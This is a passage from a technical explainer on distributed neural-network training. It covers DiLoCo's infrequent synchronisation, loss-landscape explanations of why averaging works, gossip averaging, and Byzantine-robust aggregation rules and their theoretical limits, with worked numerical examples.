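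In the single-node column, the node has no others to exchange results with, but it still takes the outer momentum step every 30 steps. That alone was enough to beat ordinary training at every size, and two nodes never did better than one. So the advantage over lock-step training appears to come from the outer optimiser, while dividing the work among nodes makes the results slightly worse.

DiLoCo also handled large batches better than ordinary training did. Doubling or quadrupling the batch size seriously harmed ordinary training but had little effect on single-node DiLoCo. With a fixed amount of data, quadrupling the batch size cuts the number of steps to a quarter, which shortens the run if enough chips are available.

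Loss rose with the number of local steps, but less so for larger models. The exception was synchronising at every step, which gave the highest loss. The best outer step size also grew with the number of local steps, which is surprising because nodes that have moved further apart would seem to need smaller steps.

Both studies judged models mainly by their average loss on web text, and Charles and colleagues added three multiple-choice tests. Two models can have the same average scores and still respond differently to rare inputs, so these results show that the models are similar in quality but not how similarly they behave.

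Synchronising less often saves bandwidth, which is the reason to accept any difference it makes to the model. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, sites training a 10-billion-parameter model needed a connection of about 105 gigabits per second to spend half their time computing if they synchronised after every step. If they synchronised every 100 steps, 1.4 gigabits per second was enough.

A company with enough money can avoid infrequent synchronisation by building a fast network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run that synchronises at every step across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, compared with nearly five seconds to process a batch. The network would cost about $410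 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Infrequent synchronisation therefore matters most to those who cannot build such a network, especially organisers of runs over the internet.

### Why averaging works at all

Averaging the parameters of two good neural networks may not give a good network. A model with two parameters shows when it does. The model's output is the product $w_1 w_2$ and the right answer is 4, so the loss is $(w_1 w_2 - 4)^2$. Any two numbers whose product is 4 are a perfect solution. In each row of the table, both nodes have reached such a solution.

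| Node 1 | Node 2 | Average | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (1.6, 2.5) | (1.8, 2.25) | 0.0025 |
| (1, 4) | (4, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) | 5.06 |
| (2, 2) | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) | 16 |

The perfect solutions lie along two curved valleys, one where both parameters are positive and one where both are negative. In the first row, the nodes are close together in the same valley, and the straight line between them stays near the valley floor. In the second row, they are in the same valley but so far apart that the line cuts across the bend. In the last row, they are in different valleys separated by a ridge, which can happen when they start from different random parameters.

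Two models are *linearly connected* if the loss stays low along the straight line between their parameters. A rise in loss along that line is a *loss barrier*. A large network has a vast number of equivalent solutions, because swapping two of its internal units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Networks that start from different random parameters tend to reach different solutions. This is why McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two models trained to classify digits gave a good model only if both had started from the same parameters.

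Douillard and colleagues credit research on *linear mode connectivity* as an inspiration for DiLoCo. This research shows that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can surprisingly easily be connected by a straight line in weight space without crossing a barrier of higher loss. Most of it averages the models once, after they have all finished training. DiLoCo averages them throughout training, and each round returns all the nodes to a common point before they can move too far apart.

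How far the nodes' models can drift apart without harm depends on the model and the task. Ortiz and colleagues (2021) concluded from experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that local training works poorly at scale, especially with 16 or more nodes and no pretraining. Douillard and colleagues trained language models on up to 64 nodes without a significant loss in performance. Starting all the nodes from the same random parameters, rather than from a pretrained model, worsened perplexity by only 0.1. They suspected that averaging causes less interference in larger models. The narrowing gaps up to 2.4 billion parameters fit that idea, but the four-node results for larger models do not add support.

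### Drift towards flat minima

A model *generalises* well if it performs well on examples outside its training set. Many researchers believe that models generalise better at *flat minima*, where the loss rises slowly in all directions, than at sharp ones. One intuition is that the loss on new examples has a slightly different shape from the loss on training examples, and a small shift changes the loss less at a flat minimum.

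Local steps can steer training towards flat minima even if all the nodes draw on the same data. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, worked out why for plain gradient steps on random batches (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD). The mechanism is visible in a model with two parameters and the loss

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + y^2)\,x^2$$

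The loss is zero wherever $x = 0$, so the valley floor runs along the $y$ direction. The curvature of the walls is $1 + y^2$, which makes the valley widest at $y = 0$. The gradient is zero on the floor, so without noise a model would stay wherever it landed. But each batch is a random sample, and the noise keeps moving $x$ slightly to either side. The gradient in the $y$ direction is $y x^2$, and $x^2$ is positive on both sides of the floor, so each of these movements pushes $y$ towards 0, the flattest part of the valley.

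When eight nodes train in lock-step, averaging their gradients cancels most of the noise before each step, so $x^2$ is on average an eighth of what it would be for a single node. With many local steps, each node has the full noise of its own small batches, and the push towards $y = 0$ is up to eight times as strong. When the nodes then average their models, their random displacements in $x$ largely cancel, but their shared movement in $y$ remains.

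Averaging also brings $x$ back near zero, and the noise needs some steps to build up again. In Gu and colleagues' theory, $N$ nodes taking $K$ local steps with learning rate $\alpha$ strengthen the push, in a direction with curvature $\lambda$, by a factor of

$$1 + (N-1)\,\psi(2\alpha K\lambda), \qquad \psi(x) = \frac{e^{-x} - 1 + x}{x}$$

The function $\psi$ rises from 0 to 1. For eight nodes, the factor is 1.3 when $2\alpha K\lambda$ is 0.1, 3.6 when it is 1, and 7.3 when it is 10. If an operator halves the learning rate, the nodes need at least twice as many local steps to keep the same effect.

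Gu and colleagues found in experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that local steps improve generalisation under three conditions.

- *The learning rate must be small.* With a large one, the nodes had trouble reducing the loss in the first place, and the benefit disappeared even if they started from a pretrained model.
- *Training must be long.* Over roughly $1/\alpha$ steps, the local and lock-step models provably stay close together. The difference in drift builds up over about $1/\alpha^2$ steps. In the first few passes through the data, local training did worse.
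- *The number of local steps must suit the learning rate.* As they raised it, accuracy on ImageNet first rose and then fell, because nodes that wander too far no longer follow the valley.

These conditions explain some earlier disagreements about when to switch from lock-step to local training. Operators usually lower the learning rate in stages, so switching early means training locally at a high learning rate. Switching late leaves too little time for the drift to have much effect.

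Local steps raised test accuracy modestly when training started from a pretrained model and used the best learning rate for ordinary training. The gain was 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, with 750 steps per round, and 0.3 points on ImageNet, with 26 steps per round. The theory proves that the drift occurs under certain assumptions about the loss, but the idea that stronger drift improves accuracy is a hypothesis that the experiments support.

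This mechanism does not explain DiLoCo's good results on language models. For a single node, $N - 1$ is 0 and the factor is 1, yet single-node DiLoCo beat ordinary training at every size. Language models are also usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, and training probably stops well before they have spent long on a valley floor.

### Gossip averaging and consensus distance

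In the methods described so far, every exchange leaves all nodes with the same model. In gossip averaging, each node mixes its model only with its neighbours' models, so the models never become identical during training. Suppose four nodes form a ring, and at each exchange a node gives its own value a weight of 1/2 and each neighbour's a weight of 1/4. Node 1 starts with 8 and the others with 0.

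| Exchanges | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Consensus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.125 |

The average stays at 2, and every node approaches it. Node 3 is opposite node 1 and not directly linked to it, so node 1's value reaches it only at the second exchange. The value arrives by two routes, each with a weight of 1/4 × 1/4, so node 3 receives an eighth of the original 8.

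The *consensus distance* in the last column measures how far the nodes are from agreement. It is the average squared distance between each node's model and the mean of all the models:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert w^j - \bar{w} \rVert^2$$

In the small ring, it falls by three-quarters with each exchange after the first. Larger rings mix far more slowly. With 16 nodes and the same weights, a value needs eight exchanges to reach the opposite side, and the most persistent differences between nodes shrink by only about 4% per exchange.

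During training, each node mixes in its neighbours' models and takes a gradient step of its own:

$$w_{t+1}^j = \sum_k P_{jk}\, w_t^k - \alpha\, g_j(w_t^j)$$

Here $P_{jk}$ is the weight that node $j$ gives to node $k$'s model. Gradient steps move the models apart, while mixing brings them closer together. In *Decentralized SGD and Average-direction SAM are Asymptotically Equivalent*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2023) proved that the remaining differences between the models also have a useful side effect, although earlier theory had treated them as purely harmful.

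SAM stands for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for flat minima by reducing the loss at points around the current parameters. The average-direction version uses the average loss over random displacements. Gossip training does nearly the same thing at no extra cost. Each node computes its gradient at a slightly different point, so the average of those gradients approximates the gradient of the loss averaged over the whole neighbourhood. In the valley example, if the nodes are scattered across the valley with variance $s$, the average loss is

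$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + y^2)(x^2 + s)$$

On the valley floor, where $x = 0$, this leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}s(1 + y^2)$, which is lowest at $y = 0$. The scattered nodes therefore move towards the flattest part of the valley, much like nodes that take many local steps.

The approximation is good only when the nodes are close to agreement, because its error grows with the cube of their distance from the mean. Within that limit, more disagreement strengthens the bias towards flat minima but makes optimisation less accurate. In large, sparsely connected networks of nodes, the lost accuracy can outweigh the benefit of flat minima, so the model generalises worse.

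The advantage of gossip training is clearest with large batches. Averaging over a large batch removes most of the gradient noise that helps ordinary SGD find flat minima, but the effect of differences between the nodes' models does not shrink as the total batch grows. Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ring of 16 nodes and total batches of 1,024 and 8,192 images, and reported that the results support the theory.

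The best amount of disagreement between nodes changes as training proceeds. Zhu and colleagues recount experiments by Kong and colleagues (2021), who found that the consensus distance has to stay below a critical level early in training for good optimisation. In the middle phases, a noticeable distance could make the model generalise better than centralised training. An operator could therefore let nodes mix often at first and less often later. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that local steps do harm in the first few passes through the data. However, DiLoCo performed only slightly worse when started from random weights, which suggests that infrequent synchronisation may do less harm early in training for language models.

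## How can one faulty node wreck an average, and what prevents it?

A single node that sends a wrong update can make an average useless. Suppose five nodes send the server their updates for one parameter. Four honest nodes send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the fifth sends −50. The four honest updates average 1.0, but all five average −9.2, so the parameter moves about nine times as far as it should, and in the wrong direction.

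The fifth node is called Byzantine whether a saboteur controls it or its chip is broken. *Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a rule whose result stays close to the honest nodes' average, whatever the Byzantine nodes send.

### Why every weighted average fails

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no linear aggregation rule withstands even one Byzantine node. A linear rule multiplies each of the $N$ updates $x_k$ by a fixed, non-zero weight $\lambda_k$ and adds up the results:

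$$F = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \lambda_k x_k$$

Suppose node $N$ is Byzantine and its owner wants the result to be $U$. The node sends

$$x_N = \frac{1}{\lambda_N}\Bigl(U - \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \lambda_k x_k\Bigr)$$

When the server adds this to the other terms, the honest updates cancel and $F = U$. That completes the proof.

In the example, every weight is 1/5 and the honest updates add up to 4. The fifth node can make the average 3 by sending 5 × 3 − 4 = 11, or stop training by sending −4, which makes the average 0. An attacker must know the other updates to control the average this exactly, but one who doesn't know them can still send a number large enough to outweigh them.

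FedAvg is a linear rule with weights $n_k/n$. Giving a node less weight does not help, because the node can send a proportionally larger update. The server would have to set the weight to zero, which requires knowing which node is Byzantine. DiLoCo's outer momentum doesn't help either, because it takes the corrupted average as input. Gossip averaging has the same weakness, because each node computes a weighted average of its neighbours' models.

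### Median and trimmed mean

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately.

The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the nodes' values for a parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two. The five values in order are −50, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so the median is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the fifth node had sent −50 million. As long as fewer than half the nodes are Byzantine, the median cannot fall outside the range of the honest nodes' values.

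The *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average about 0.97. This also removes the 1.1 from an honest node, because the faulty value could have been at either end.

To use the trimmed mean, an operator must assume an upper limit on the share of Byzantine nodes. If a sixth node also sent −50 and the server still dropped only one value at each end, the result would be −11.8, while the median would be 0.95. Setting the limit too high is safer than setting it too low, but it discards more honest updates.

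Yin and colleagues tested both rules by training a simple handwritten-digit classifier on 40 nodes. On two of the nodes, they replaced every label with 9 minus the label, so that a 0 became a 9. These nodes computed gradients correctly on the corrupted data, and their updates were of ordinary size. The two nodes reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

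### Krum and the geometric median

The server could instead compare whole updates and choose the one with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this works against one Byzantine node but fails against two. Suppose a second Byzantine node joins the example as the sixth node. The first has already pulled the mean away from the honest values, and the second sends −9.2, which is exactly the mean of all six values. The mean always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server chooses −9.2.

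Their own rule, Krum, compares each update only with the updates closest to it. With $N$ nodes, of which at most $b$ are Byzantine, it works as follows.

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its $N - b - 2$ nearest neighbours.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

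With five nodes and one Byzantine node, each score covers two neighbours.

| Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0 + 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0 + 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| −50 | 2,590.81 + 2,601 | 5,191.81 |

Krum returns 1.0. The original proof requires $2b + 2 < N$, where $b$ of the $N$ nodes are Byzantine, so tolerating two Byzantine nodes requires at least seven nodes in all. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) extended the guarantee to any Byzantine minority by counting one more neighbour in each score.

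A variant called MultiKrum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m = 4$, it averages the four honest updates in the example and returns 1.0. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum because it performs better than Krum, but nobody had proved it robust until that paper did.

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance (not squared distance) to all the updates. Squaring would give distant updates much more influence, but without it every update pulls equally hard, however far away it is. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it is 1.0 in the example.

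With several parameters, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can differ. Suppose three honest nodes send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change, although every node sent a nonzero update. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average. No general formula gives the geometric median exactly. A server can approximate it by computing weighted averages repeatedly, each time giving less weight to updates far from the current estimate.

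### Norm clipping

*Norm clipping* keeps the average but limits how large any update can be. The norm $\lVert x \rVert$ of an update is its length as a vector. If it exceeds a limit $\rho$, the server shrinks the update to length $\rho$ and keeps its direction:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\rho}{\lVert x \rVert}\right)$$

With a limit of $\rho = 2$, clipping changes the −50 to −2, and the average becomes 0.4. The parameter now moves in the right direction, but less than half as far as it should. One node out of $N$ can contribute at most $\rho/N$ to the average. If the operator sets the limit too low, clipping also shrinks honest updates.

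Clipping can be refined by measuring each update's distance from a reference point instead of from zero. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes *centred clipping*, which uses momentum from earlier rounds as the reference. If the reference is 0.8 and the limit is 0.5, the honest updates stay as they are, the faulty −50 becomes 0.3, and the average is 0.86. Some open runs go further and scale every update to the same size.

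### A common definition of robustness

Early papers measured robustness in different ways, which made their guarantees hard to compare. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed a single definition in *Fixing by Mixing*. Let $S$ be any set of $N - b$ updates, and let $\bar{x}_S$ be their average. A rule $F$ is robust with coefficient $\kappa$ if, for all possible updates and every such set,

$$\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_N) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{k \in S} \lVert x_k - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

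The left side is the squared distance between the rule's result and the average of $S$. The sum on the right, divided by the number of updates in $S$, is the variance of those updates. The server cannot identify the honest nodes, so the inequality has to hold for every set that could be the honest one. In their primer *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot (2023) count nodes with corrupt data as Byzantine, so $b$ includes both these nodes and machines that misbehave.

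In the example, the honest average is 1.0 and the honest variance is 0.005. The trimmed mean is off by 0.033, so its squared error is 0.0011, or 0.22 times the variance. The plain mean is off by 10.2, and its squared error is more than 20,000 times the variance. That ratio grows without limit as the wrong value gets larger, so no fixed $\kappa$ bounds it for the plain mean.

The table compares the rules. The cost column shows approximately how the server's work grows with $N$ nodes and $d$ parameters. The last column applies proven bounds to a run in which 10 of 100 nodes are Byzantine. Bareilles and colleagues proved the bounds for Krum and MultiKrum, and Allouah and colleagues proved the others.

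| Rule | Result in the example | Cost | Byzantine nodes tolerated | $\kappa$ is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −9.2 | $dN$ | None | No bound |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | $dN$ | Fewer than half | 5.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | $dN \log N$ | Fewer than half, with enough trimming | 0.84 |
| Geometric median, to precision $\epsilon$ | 1.0 | $dN + d/\epsilon^2$ | Fewer than half | 5.1 |
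| Krum | 1.0 | $dN^2$ | Fewer than half, in the extended version | 6.6 |
| MultiKrum, averaging $N - b$ updates | 1.0 | $dN^2$ | Fewer than half | 2.6 |
| Norm clipping at length 2 | 0.4 | $dN$ | No fixed limit; the error grows with their share | No bound |

These are worst-case limits, and a rule may do better. For Krum, however, Bareilles and colleagues constructed a case in which the ratio is 1.2, above the trimmed mean's limit of 0.84. The updates in that case are split almost equally between two values. The honest average lies between them, but Krum can return only one of the two.

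Clipping with a fixed limit does not meet the definition. If four honest nodes all send 1.0, their variance is zero and a robust rule must return 1.0, but clipping at 2 still returns 0.4. Clipping limits the error in absolute terms, but not relative to how closely the honest nodes agree.

### Why a majority is necessary

No rule can meet the definition if half or more of the nodes are Byzantine. Suppose three nodes send 1 and three send −50. If the first three are honest, their variance is zero, so the rule must return 1. If the other three are honest, it must return −50. The server receives the same six numbers either way, so no rule can be right in both cases.

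Byzantine nodes cause some unavoidable error even in the minority. Suppose four of five nodes send 0 and one sends 1. If the node that sent 1 is Byzantine, the honest nodes agree and the rule must return 0. But the Byzantine node could be one of those that sent 0. The honest updates are then 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. Returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance, so $\kappa$ cannot be less than ⅓. Allouah and colleagues proved that, in general,

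$$\kappa \ge \frac{b}{N - 2b}$$

With 100 nodes, this minimum is 0.125 for 10 Byzantine nodes, 0.5 for 25 and 24.5 for 49.

The limit applies to the nodes picked in each round. Suppose 30% of a large population of phones are Byzantine and the server picks ten at random. In about 15% of rounds, at least five of the ten will be Byzantine. If the server picks 100 phones instead, a Byzantine majority is extremely unlikely.

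### Convergence to a neighbourhood

A robust rule limits the error in each step, but these errors can keep the model from reaching the optimum. Allouah and colleagues analysed training in which every honest node sends its exact gradient at the shared parameters. Let $F_H$ be the average loss of the honest nodes and $F_H^*$ its lowest possible value. Let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the honest nodes' gradient dissimilarity. After $T$ steps, the resulting model $\hat{w}$ satisfies

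$$\lVert \nabla F_H(\hat{w}) \rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(F_H(w_0) - F_H^*)}{T}$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The second term shrinks as training goes on, but the first does not. With the trimmed mean's $\kappa$ of 0.84 and $G = 1$, the gradient may never get smaller than 1.84. If the loss is a parabola with curvature 1, the model could stop 1.84 away from the optimum. For a neural network the guarantee is weaker still, because a small gradient does not show that the loss is low.

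Better rules can reduce this error but not eliminate it. Allouah and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, when honest nodes' data differ, every algorithm leaves an error of at least order $G^2 b/N$. The theorem also assumes a single gradient per exchange. In federated training, client drift over many local steps can spread the honest pseudo-gradients further apart, which loosens the limit on the error. Attackers can exploit this by repeating small biases every round.

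Identical data distributions do not remove the problem, because each node has only a finite sample. Yin and colleagues considered $N$ nodes with $s$ examples each, a share $\alpha$ of them Byzantine. For a broad class of simple losses, the error of any algorithm is at least of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

With 100 honest nodes, the expression in brackets is 0.1. If 10 of them are Byzantine, it doubles to 0.2. Adding nodes while the Byzantine share stays at a tenth cannot bring it below 0.1, but giving each node more data reduces the whole error.

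Noise from random batches can also void Krum's original guarantee, which holds only if the true gradient is several times larger than the typical error in one node's gradient. With five nodes, one of them Byzantine, the gradient must be more than about 4.2 times the error. In the running example, the typical error is 0.07, so the gradient must exceed 0.3. A gradient of 1.0 easily meets this condition, but gradients shrink as training approaches an optimum, and below 0.3 the guarantee no longer applies. With 10 Byzantine nodes out of 100, the required ratio rises to about 21, which is hard to achieve without very large batches.

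### The price when nobody attacks

A server that always returned zero would be immune to Byzantine nodes, as Yin and colleagues point out, but it would learn nothing. Practical rules also give up some useful information. Suppose the fifth node in the example is honest and sends 2.0 because its data are unusual. The correct average is 1.2, but the median is 1.0 and the trimmed mean is 1.03, so both rules discard most of that node's effect on the average.

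Robust aggregation rules also average out less noise than a plain average does. If 100 honest nodes have independent errors of the same size, averaging reduces the variance a hundredfold. Krum loses most of that benefit because it uses a single node's update, while MultiKrum keeps more of it. The median comes closer to the average. With many nodes and bell-shaped errors, its variance is about 57% higher, so an operator would need about 57% more nodes to get the same precision.

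The extra computation depends on the rule. Krum compares every pair of updates across all parameters, which means 4,950 comparisons for 100 nodes and 499,500 for 1,000. Memory can also be a problem. A server computing an average can add each update to a running total and then delete it, but a simple implementation of a median or Krum stores all the updates at once. For a model with one billion parameters, the updates from 100 nodes take up 400 gigabytes.

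Some newer rules need more communication. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) propose learning each node's weight during training. This takes two exchanges per training step instead of one, although they report that faster progress can make up for the extra traffic.

### Hardware that miscalculates silently

*Silent data corruption* occurs when hardware returns a wrong result without signalling an error. The best recent evidence comes from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Checks that ran during 35 million GPU-hours of ByteDance's language model training found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. In one run on about 10,000 GPUs, a faulty GPU caused a sudden jump in the loss, and engineers had to remove that GPU and resume training.

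At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Other companies' figures are similar. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

Lei and colleagues traced one fault to matrix multiplication and repeated the same calculation 920,000 times. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but on rare occasions the GPU returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. A single infinite value makes an average infinite, but a median of mostly correct values would be unaffected.

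Smaller errors are harder to catch. Ma and colleagues trained identical models on healthy nodes and on 15 nodes that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent errors. Some intermediate values were wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the error in the whole gradient never exceeded about 5% of the gradient's size in any one step. The models still drifted to different parameters, while their pretraining loss stayed similar. During fine-tuning, some faulty nodes caused jumps in the loss, and a few of these jumps ruined the model.

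Robust aggregation would probably let a 5% error through, because honest gradients from different batches often differ by more than that. The size of an error also doesn't reliably predict how much harm it does. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage.

Testing GPUs before a run does not solve the problem either. When Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, only one run went wrong. Standard diagnostic tests find about 70% of faulty GPUs and can take more than eight hours.

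Their system, AEGIS, therefore checks calculations during training. One of its methods uses a *checksum*. If $C$ is the product of matrices $A$ and $B$, the row sums of $C$ must equal $A$ multiplied by the row sums of $B$. Checking this takes far less computation than multiplying the matrices again, and a mismatch suggests an error. Training uses low-precision numbers, so rounding also causes small mismatches. AEGIS flags suspicious calculations and repeats them when the GPU would otherwise be idle. The checks slowed training by 0.86%, and other tests later found only one incident that AEGIS had missed.

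A company can require such checks on every GPU it owns, but the organisers of an open run cannot be sure that a stranger's machine performs them, because a Byzantine node can also falsely report that its calculations were correct.

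## Where do the guarantees of robust averaging end?

Robust aggregation limits the error in a single round, but a run has thousands of rounds, and an error too small to notice in one can recur in all the others. The guarantees also weaken when honest nodes hold different data, when the model has many parameters, and when no server collects the updates.

### Small biases that add up

Honest updates vary because each node computes its gradient on a random batch. A Byzantine update that deviates no more than the honest ones looks ordinary. The honest deviations point in random directions and cancel over time, but Byzantine nodes can deviate in the same direction in every round. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) showed that limited changes to many parameters were enough to evade all the defences that existed at the time.

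Suppose the honest updates for one parameter follow a bell curve around the true gradient $g$, with a standard deviation of 1. A fifth of the nodes are Byzantine and always send $g - 1$. About 16% of the honest updates are even lower, so the Byzantine updates don't stand out. With many nodes, the median of all the updates is about $g - 0.32$. Training settles where the median is zero, so $g$ is about 0.32 there instead of 0. If the loss is a parabola with curvature 1, the model stops about 0.32 from the optimum, and more rounds will not bring it closer.

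Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that every rule without memory has this weakness. Such a rule uses only the current round's updates, so its results would be the same if the nodes swapped names between rounds. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all fit this description. For any such rule, there is a simple bowl-shaped loss on which the model's expected loss stays above the minimum by at least the order of

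$$\frac{b}{N} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $b$ of the $N$ nodes are Byzantine, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in one node's gradient, and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the loss. The number of rounds does not appear in this expression.

Their remedy is for each node to send a running average of its gradients, called *worker momentum*, instead of the latest gradient:

$$m_t^k = \beta\, m_{t-1}^k + (1 - \beta)\, g_t^k$$

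With $\beta = 0.9$, each node's momentum averages roughly its last ten gradients. In the example, this reduces the standard deviation of the honest updates from 1 to about 0.23, but leaves the Byzantine updates' constant bias of −1 unchanged. The Byzantine updates are then more than four standard deviations from the honest average and easy to spot. Even if the server keeps them, the median is off by only about 0.07. The nodes have to do this averaging themselves, because outer momentum like DiLoCo's would accumulate the bias too.

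Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with worker momentum and a suitable robust rule, the error shrinks towards zero as training continues, provided that all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution. But training takes longer. Ignoring constants, a run with 10 Byzantine nodes among 100 needs about 11 times as many rounds as a run with none to reach the same accuracy. They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 nodes, of which 5 or 11 were Byzantine, depending on the attack. Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate with every rule they tried. Centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from a reference point, did best in almost all the tests.

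The defence depends on recognising nodes from one round to the next. If different nodes can be Byzantine in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which a federation of hospitals can do easily. Most phones take part too rarely for this defence to work. Attackers can also adapt to memory. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presented an attack that gets around centred clipping by using the momentum that the server broadcasts.

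### Unusual data or sabotage?

Momentum removes noise from each node's gradients, but not the differences caused by lasting differences in the nodes' data. Suppose that, round after round, seven of ten nodes report 0 for some parameter and the other three report 10. The correct average is 3 if all ten are honest and 0 if the three are Byzantine. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any estimate it returns is off by at least 1.5 in one of them.

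The median and a trimmed mean that drops three values at each end both return 0. This is correct if the three nodes are saboteurs, but off by 3 if they are hospitals with unusual patients.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) used this argument in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* to prove a lower bound of order $G^2 b/N$ on the error of a training run, where $G^2$ is an upper bound on the honest nodes' gradient dissimilarity. The lower bound holds however many gradients the nodes compute, because it comes from missing information, not slow optimisation.

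They also identified a way around it. A model with enough parameters may be able to fit every honest node's data at once. All the honest gradients then vanish at the same point, so the honest nodes agree more as training goes on, and a saboteur stands out near the end. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this condition typical of modern networks. It is doubtful for a keyboard model, because its users may finish the same sentence differently.

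### A breakdown point below one half

A rule's *breakdown point* is the share of Byzantine nodes above which it has no guarantees. The breakdown point is one half when there are no lasting differences between nodes' data, but heterogeneous data can lower it for every possible rule.

The proof starts from a flaw in the usual way of measuring heterogeneity, which sets a fixed limit $G^2$ on how much honest gradients differ. Even simple models break such a limit. If one node's loss is $\frac{1}{2}w^2$ and another's is constant, their gradients are $w$ and 0. The variance of the two is $w^2/4$, which has no upper limit. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the disagreement grow with the average gradient:

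$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k \in H} \lVert \nabla F_k(w) - \nabla F_H(w) \rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\, \lVert \nabla F_H(w) \rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest nodes and $F_H$ is their average loss. In the two-node example, the average gradient is $w/2$, so the condition holds with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee anything once the Byzantine share reaches

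$$\frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

A variation on the ten nodes shows why. Suppose three nodes have their optimum at 0, three have it at 10, and the remaining four have no gradient for this parameter. (A phone whose owner never types a certain word is in roughly this position for the parameters that represent the word.) If the three nodes at 10 are Byzantine, the honest optimum is 0. If the three at 0 are Byzantine, the honest optimum is 10. The four nodes with no gradient don't help distinguish the two cases. The same argument holds if 10 is replaced with 10 million, so the error has no limit, even though seven of the ten nodes are honest. In both cases the variance of the honest gradients is 4/3 of their squared average, so $B^2 = 4/3$ and the formula gives a breakdown point of exactly 30%.

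Below the breakdown point some error remains. The final loss can exceed the minimum by at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{b}{N - (2 + B^2)\,b} \cdot G^2$$

The table applies this bound to 100 nodes, with $G$ and $\mu$ both equal to 1.

| Byzantine nodes | $B^2 = 0$ | $B^2 = 1$ | $B^2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 24 | 0.058 | 0.107 | 0.75 |
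| 30 | 0.094 | 0.375 | No limit |
| 40 | 0.25 | No limit | No limit |

With few Byzantine nodes, $B$ hardly matters. Near the breakdown point, a few more of them make a great difference.

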